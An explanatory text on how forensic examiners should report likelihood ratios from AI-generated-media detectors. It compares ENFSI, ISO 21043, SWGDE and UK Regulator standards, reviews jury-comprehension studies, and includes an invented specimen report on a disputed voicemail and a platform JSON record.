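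Experiments that compare a graded label, such as "probably AI-generated", with a yes-or-no label are hard to find. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a related design in which participants imagine a platform that automatically labels AI-generated content, and half also learn that the system can miss AI content and mislabel human work. All participants then rate the accuracy and trustworthiness of the same four posts, and how willing they would be to share or check them. A platform could run a stronger version by randomly showing some of its users a yes-or-no label and others a graded one, then measuring whether their belief in each post varies with the strength of the evidence. The test should include unlabelled posts, because a graded label might make people trust those even more.

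## What should a report say, and will its readers understand it?

A platform's label has room for only a few words, but an examiner's report to a court can run to several pages. Existing standards cover much of what that report should contain, although they disagree on some points.

### What the standards require

ENFSI's *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, applies to every forensic discipline. An examiner who tells a court how strong a finding is must base this on a likelihood ratio (LR). The report should state the two hypotheses, the items examined, the findings and the case information that the examiner relied on, and warn that the conclusion may change if that information does. The examiner can express the LR as a number, in words or both, but the report must always indicate its order of magnitude.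 ENFSI gives this scale as an example:

| LR | Support for the first hypothesis over the second |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2–10 | Weak |
| 10–100 | Moderate |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong |
| 1,000,000 and above | Extremely strong |

An LR of 1/50 provides moderate support for the second hypothesis. The examiner has to find the number first and then look up the words that describe it.

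People sometimes misquote the ENFSI scale. Negroni and colleagues, for example, use "moderately strong" for likelihood ratios between 1,000 and 10,000, which ENFSI calls "strong". The scale also has no term for ratios between 1 and 2, where many findings of "authentic" fall if the generator is new.

In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) ties the precision of the likelihood ratio (LR) to the quality of the data. With a large and relevant data set, the examiner reports two significant figures for an LR of 10 or more. With limited data that another expert can inspect, the examiner gives only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable". An examiner who relies on experience alone describes the strength of the evidence in words and warns that other experts may disagree.

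ENFSI is stricter on that last point. It requires even an examiner who relies on experience to put a number on each probability, and says that one who cannot assign an LR cannot evaluate the findings. *Current state*, a review of DNA transfer evidence, calls the resulting situation "ambiguous". For detectors, neither form of experience substitutes well for test data, because an examiner cannot learn from listening to recordings how often a neural network will give them a certain score.

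ENFSI and the Regulator also disagree about scales. ENFSI considers it incorrect for a laboratory to use different scales for different types of evidence, while the Regulator allows disciplines to develop their own. ENFSI's rule seems better for juries, who may hear "strong support" from a DNA expert and a detector expert in the same trial.

Two parts of the international standard ISO 21043 were published in June 2025. ISO's *Forensic sciences — Part 4* (2025) covers interpretation by people and by statistical models, and includes clauses on LRs and categorical opinions. It requires methods to suit their intended use but only recommends validation studies. ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), the part on reporting, recommends that examiners state known limitations. If they do not, the report must mention that information about the limitations is available. This is too lenient for a detector,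 because a generator it was not tested on can change the LR so much that the report should state that limitation beside the result.

ISO 21043 is nevertheless becoming the common reference. In an addendum to their earlier criticism of European accreditation guidance, Morrison, Biedermann and colleagues (2026) report that the accreditation body deleted its two forensic examples and now refers forensic laboratories to ISO's parts on interpretation and reporting. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) offers advice for laboratories that want to conform to the standard and also use validated LR systems.

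In the US, SWGDAM (2025), a working group on DNA methods, has a separate guideline for DNA laboratories on reporting LRs. For image examiners, SWGDE, a working group on digital evidence, has *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025), version 2.0. It covers AI-generated images and tells examiners to study both the visible scene and the file's structure. It also warns that software can now alter a single image without leaving anything an examiner can detect, so examiners should ask for a series of images or a video.

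SWGDE's example hypotheses are that the image is authentic and that it is not. These are too broad for a likelihood ratio, because "not authentic" could mean a wholly generated picture or a real one with a single cloned patch of sky. SWGDE also accepts the conclusion that manipulation is "unlikely". ENFSI does not allow this kind of conclusion, which gives the probability of the hypothesis rather than of the findings.

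### How people interpret likelihood ratios

*What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 papers that tested whether people understand LRs. The participants included students, members of the public, people from jury pools and criminal justice professionals. In many of the experiments, participants estimated the odds of a hypothesis before and after they learned the LR. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives the LR they effectively used. For example, someone who moves from odds of 1:4 to odds of 2:1 has used an LR of 8.

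Most people used an LR much closer to 1 than the one they received. When the expert reported an LR of one million, the median LR people used was often below 10. Presenting the evidence in words or as a random-match probability (the chance that a random item would match) did not solve this.

Some of this caution is reasonable. A juror who thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the laboratory mixed up the samples should not use an LR much above 100. In seven of the papers, participants also judged the defendant's guilt, which depends on more than the source of the evidence. But in an experiment by Bali and colleagues, participants treated even an LR of 100 as if it were less than 10.

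People usually gave more weight to stronger evidence, although perhaps only in one step. In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, LRs of 5 and 55 led to about the same average probability, while LRs of 550, 5,500 and 550,000 all led to about the same higher one. Morrison and colleagues suspect a threshold between 100 and 450. If they are right, jurors may hardly distinguish a detector's LR of 5 from one of 70, although at even prior odds these mean probabilities of 83% and 99%.

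Weak evidence causes a different problem. When an expert reports weak support for one side, some people take it as support for the other, perhaps because they expected more. Martire and colleagues measured this weak-evidence effect for four formats in 2014:

| Format | Participants who showed the effect |
|---|---|
| Words only | 64% |
| Mark on a line | 38% |
| Words with the whole scale | 32% |
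| Number | 13% |

An earlier experiment by the same group found the effect when the evidence weakly supported the prosecution's hypothesis, but not when it weakly supported the alternative. ENFSI warns examiners about this misunderstanding and tells them to add an explanation if a reader might be misled. The experiment suggests that a number and the full scale would help too. ISO recommends showing the whole scale, although Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues argue against it in *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory* (2016).

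Explaining LRs has helped little. Thompson and colleagues (2025) showed participants videos of an expert reporting an LR of 30 or 3,000 for a voice comparison. Some also received an explanation of what an LR means. The researchers set aside apparently correct answers from people who started at even odds, because the prosecutor's fallacy gives the same answer in that case. Of the remaining participants, 7 of the 232 who received the explanation updated their odds correctly, compared with 2 of the 272 who didn't receive it. The fallacy was about equally common in both groups, at 13% and 17%.

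The rates are much higher when researchers ask people whether a fallacious statement is correct. In the experiment by Bali and colleagues, 93% of participants who had seen numerical LRs failed to recognise the fallacy, as did 84% of those who had seen words and 74% of those who had seen random-match probabilities. Morrison and colleagues suspect that many participants approved wording that looked familiar. Professionals make this error less often. In a 1998 study by Taroni and Aitken, criminal justice professionals accepted fallacious statements 15% of the time, and students of forensic medicine 69%.

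There is less evidence about error rates. The closest format in these studies is the random-match probability, which resembles the share of authentic files that would score as high as the disputed one. Random-match probabilities may make the fallacy slightly less common, but in one experiment, 18% of those who compared two such figures thought that 1 in 100,000 was stronger evidence than 1 in 10 million. Giving the figures as counts out of the same total, such as 1 in 1,000 and 130 in 1,000, should avoid this mistake.

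Morrison and colleagues conclude that existing research does not show which format is best. They found no experiments that tested verbal likelihood ratios, such as "much more probable if the recording is synthetic than if it is authentic", and nearly all the experiments used written materials. A report can still combine the formats that have reduced particular mistakes.

### A specimen report

Suppose a woman denies leaving a threatening voicemail and says someone cloned her voice. The invented detector below behaves like the one in the bell-curve example.

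| Line | Text of the report |
|---|---|
| Item | A 41-second voicemail from 3 September 2026, copied from the recipient's phone. |
| First hypothesis | One of the eight voice generators listed in the appendix produced the speech. |
| Second hypothesis | A person spoke the words, and the phone and messaging app processed the recording in the usual way. |
| Information used | The phone model, the app and the length of the recording. The examiner did not use witness statements or the file's metadata to calculate the LR. |
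| Detector | ExampleVoice 4.2, released on 1 October 2026. The laboratory tested and used the same version. |
| Validation | On 10 November 2026, the laboratory tested 1,000 genuine recordings from 1,000 speakers and 125 recordings from each of the eight generators. All went through the same phone model and app. The detector's training and calibration data contained none of these speakers or generators. |
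| Result | The detector's score is 70 times more probable if one of the eight generators produced the speech than if a person spoke the words. The test data do not support a higher figure. |
| In words | Moderate support for the first hypothesis over the second. The full scale is attached. |
| Performance in the test | 1 in 1,000 genuine recordings and 130 in 1,000 synthetic ones reached an LR of 70. About 16% of genuine recordings had an LR above 1. The log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) was 0.52. |
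| What the result does not mean | It does not give the probability that the voicemail is synthetic, which also depends on the other evidence. |
| What could change it | The detector is less effective on some generators. For a ninth generator, released in October 2026, the LR would be about 5. Other processing, such as a noise filter, would require a new test. |
| Not covered | Someone may have joined pieces of genuine speech together. The laboratory had no verified recordings of the alleged speaker to clone for the test. |
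| Range of opinion | Broad, because another expert might choose different generators. |

The voicemail scored 6, which the formula converts to an LR of about 148, or "moderately strong" support. The test data support an LR of only 70, so the cap lowers the reported support to "moderate". The uncapped value belongs in the appendix, where the opposing expert can check it, because jurors might remember it instead of the capped value if it appeared in the main text.

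The ninth generator could not have made the voicemail, because it came out a month later. The examiner includes it to show what might happen if the forger used a generator the laboratory did not test. The finding would still favour the first hypothesis, but by a factor of 5 instead of 70. The report gives this as a number because "weak support" might lead some jurors to think the finding favours a genuine recording.

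Under the Regulator's rules, the examiner would probably have to replace "70 times" with "between 10 and 100 times", because eight generators are a limited sample. The change is sensible if the scale beside it shows clearly which side the evidence supports. Cllr will mean little to a jury, but another expert can use it to judge the whole system.

*Communicating uncertainty*, from the forensic research centre LRCFS in Dundee, gives an example in which findings provide "50 times more support" for one hypothesis. A juror could take this to mean that the hypothesis is 50 times more likely to be true. The specimen's wording is longer, but its phrase "more probable if" makes it clearer that the probability is that of the score.

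ENFSI also recommends that examiners consider the possible results before they start. In this case, the examiner could tell the parties that only about 17% of recordings from the eight generators would reach an LR of 49. In the earlier example, that was the LR needed to exclude a recording under the current US rule. If the detector's result had to settle the dispute alone, the parties might decide to spend the money on finding the original device instead.

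### The sentence to leave out

The report must not contain this sentence:

> There is a 98.6% probability that the voicemail is synthetic.

An LR of 70 gives this probability only if the prior odds are even. At prior odds of 1 to 99, as in the earlier example of a call that two people overheard, the probability is 41%. The examiner has no basis for choosing either prior.

The same objection applies to "the voicemail is unlikely to be genuine". This statement still assumes a prior, but the assumption is harder to see without a number. The Regulator suggests standard report text warning against this inference. The text is worth including even though explanations have had little measurable effect, because a lawyer can quote it when someone in court makes the mistake.

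### When to give no likelihood ratio

The examiner should decline to give an LR in any of these situations:

- The laboratory cannot find or make authentic recordings that resemble the disputed one.
- The vendor has changed the detector since the test, and the laboratory cannot repeat the test.
- The test shows that the detector is badly calibrated under the conditions of the case.
- The score favours authenticity, and the court wants an LR that covers generators the laboratory has not tested.
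- Nobody can state a reasonable alternative hypothesis.

The last situation can arise when a defendant says nothing. ENFSI allows the examiner to adopt the alternative that most reasonably reflects the defendant's position, as long as the report states that a different account would require a new evaluation. The Regulator, however, warns that a meaningful evaluation may be impossible without an account from the defence.

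ENFSI counts the absence of a result as a finding, so if the detector returns no score because the recording is too noisy, that is not automatically a reason to decline. The missing score can have its own LR, as in the earlier example.

If an examiner declines to evaluate a detector's result, it would be better to leave the raw score out of the report. The report can state that the laboratory ran the detector and cannot evaluate the result, and the score can stay in the case file for the other side's expert. ENFSI permits a technical report of findings without an evaluation, if the report stresses that their strength is unknown. Under the Regulator's guidance, however, a factual report is unsuitable if readers need to draw an inference to understand or use it, and a court cannot understand a detector score of 6, or "86% fake", without drawing one.

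The Regulator's guidance also rarely permits a bare label, because an examiner can give a categorical opinion only to exclude something or when no plausible alternative remains. The detector in the specimen gave one in 1,000 genuine recordings an LR of 70, so it is still plausible that the voicemail is genuine.

### A shorter record for platforms

A platform needs a record that software can act on. For an uploaded recording with an LR of about 10, it could look like this:

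```
{
  "file_hash": "9f2c...",
  "detector": "ExampleVoice 4.2",
  "hypotheses": "phone-speech-3",
  "calibrated_on": "2026-11-10",
  "generators_tested": 8,
  "status": "ok",
  "llr": 2.3,
  "log_base": "e",
  "positive_supports": "synthetic",
  "llr_min": -2.1,
  "llr_max": 4.2,
  "llr_excludes": ["metadata", "provenance", "account_history"],
  "provenance": "none_found"
}
```

The hypotheses field refers to a published description of what counts as synthetic and what counts as authentic, which also covers filters and compression. The next fields let the platform find earlier decisions if the calibration turns out to be wrong. Stating the base and direction of the logarithm prevents the kind of reversal that SRI International's documentation could have caused.

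The limits are unequal because nobody has said which generator might have made the upload. The upper limit of 4.2 is the logarithm of 70. The lower limit of −2.1 is the logarithm of 1/8, because the laboratory has tested only eight generators. If the detector fails or declines, the report should record this in the status and leave the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) empty. A value of 0 would wrongly indicate to the platform that the detector had examined the file and found neutral evidence.

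The record contains no label, percentage or recommended action, because those depend on the platform's own priors and how it weighs the consequences of each action. Under the thresholds calculated earlier, an LR of 10 is just enough to send an ordinary upload to a reviewer, but it justifies a label on an upload from the account with a history of fakes.

### Adding metadata, provenance and witnesses

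A court will usually have other evidence about the voicemail. To add a second finding without counting anything twice, the examiner has to ask how much it contributes once the first is known:

combined LR = LR of the detector's score × LR of the second finding among files with that score

Suppose the voicemail contains no sound above a certain pitch, which is true of 50% of synthetic recordings and 10% of genuine ones. On its own, this finding has an LR of 5. Multiplying it by the detector's LR of 70 would give 350, but that could overstate the evidence, because the missing sounds may already have raised the detector's score. If 90% of synthetic recordings and 75% of genuine ones with similar scores lack those sounds, the finding has an LR of only 1.2 once the score is known, and the combined LR is 84.

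The laboratory will rarely have enough files to measure this directly. In the specimen's test, only one genuine recording reached an LR of 70. The examiner can instead fit both findings together on a larger calibration set, using logistic regression as described earlier. If that is not possible, it is safer to describe the missing sounds and leave them out of the calculation.

Metadata needs the same care. Metadata that names the right phone and app does little to rule out that someone played a cloned voice into that phone. A signed provenance record might also contain the time of the recording, but if that time and the one in the metadata both came from the phone's clock, they count as one piece of evidence, because a wrong clock would make both wrong.

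A valid signature can still be strong evidence. Suppose that 20% of genuine voicemails carry one, compared with 0.1% of fakes, because few forgers play a clone into a phone that signs its recordings. The signature then favours a genuine recording by a factor of 200. If the signature is independent of the detector's score, the combined LR is 70 / 200 = 0.35, which favours a genuine recording by a factor of about 3. But independence is doubtful, because playing a clone through a loudspeaker could change its score. The examiner should test clones recorded this way before combining the two results.

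A watermark and a detector's score can also overlap as evidence. If a generator marks all its speech, a detector trained on that speech may have learned to recognise the mark. The examiner should then report the watermark and the score as one finding, or test the detector on the generator's speech without the mark.

The court should combine the technical evidence with what witnesses report, but this only works if the examiner has not already done so. SWGDE lets examiners consider whether another party had access to the images and the skill, time and equipment to manipulate them. These questions are relevant, but a jury may also hear evidence on them.

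Suppose the jury starts at even odds and learns that very few people could have cloned the woman's voice. It gives this an LR of 1/10. With the detector's LR of 70, the posterior odds are 7 to 1, and the probability that the voicemail is synthetic is 88%. If the examiner had already taken the lack of opportunity into account and reported an LR of 7, the jury would count the same fact twice by multiplying by 1/10 again. The odds would fall to 0.7 to 1, a probability of 41%.

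To prevent this, the specimen lists the information behind the LR. SWGDE and the Regulator also want laboratories to give examiners only the case information relevant to their task, and SWGDE suggests that a case manager could rewrite the request before assigning an examiner. The examiner in the voicemail case needs to know the phone model and the app, but not whether the woman has threatened anyone before.
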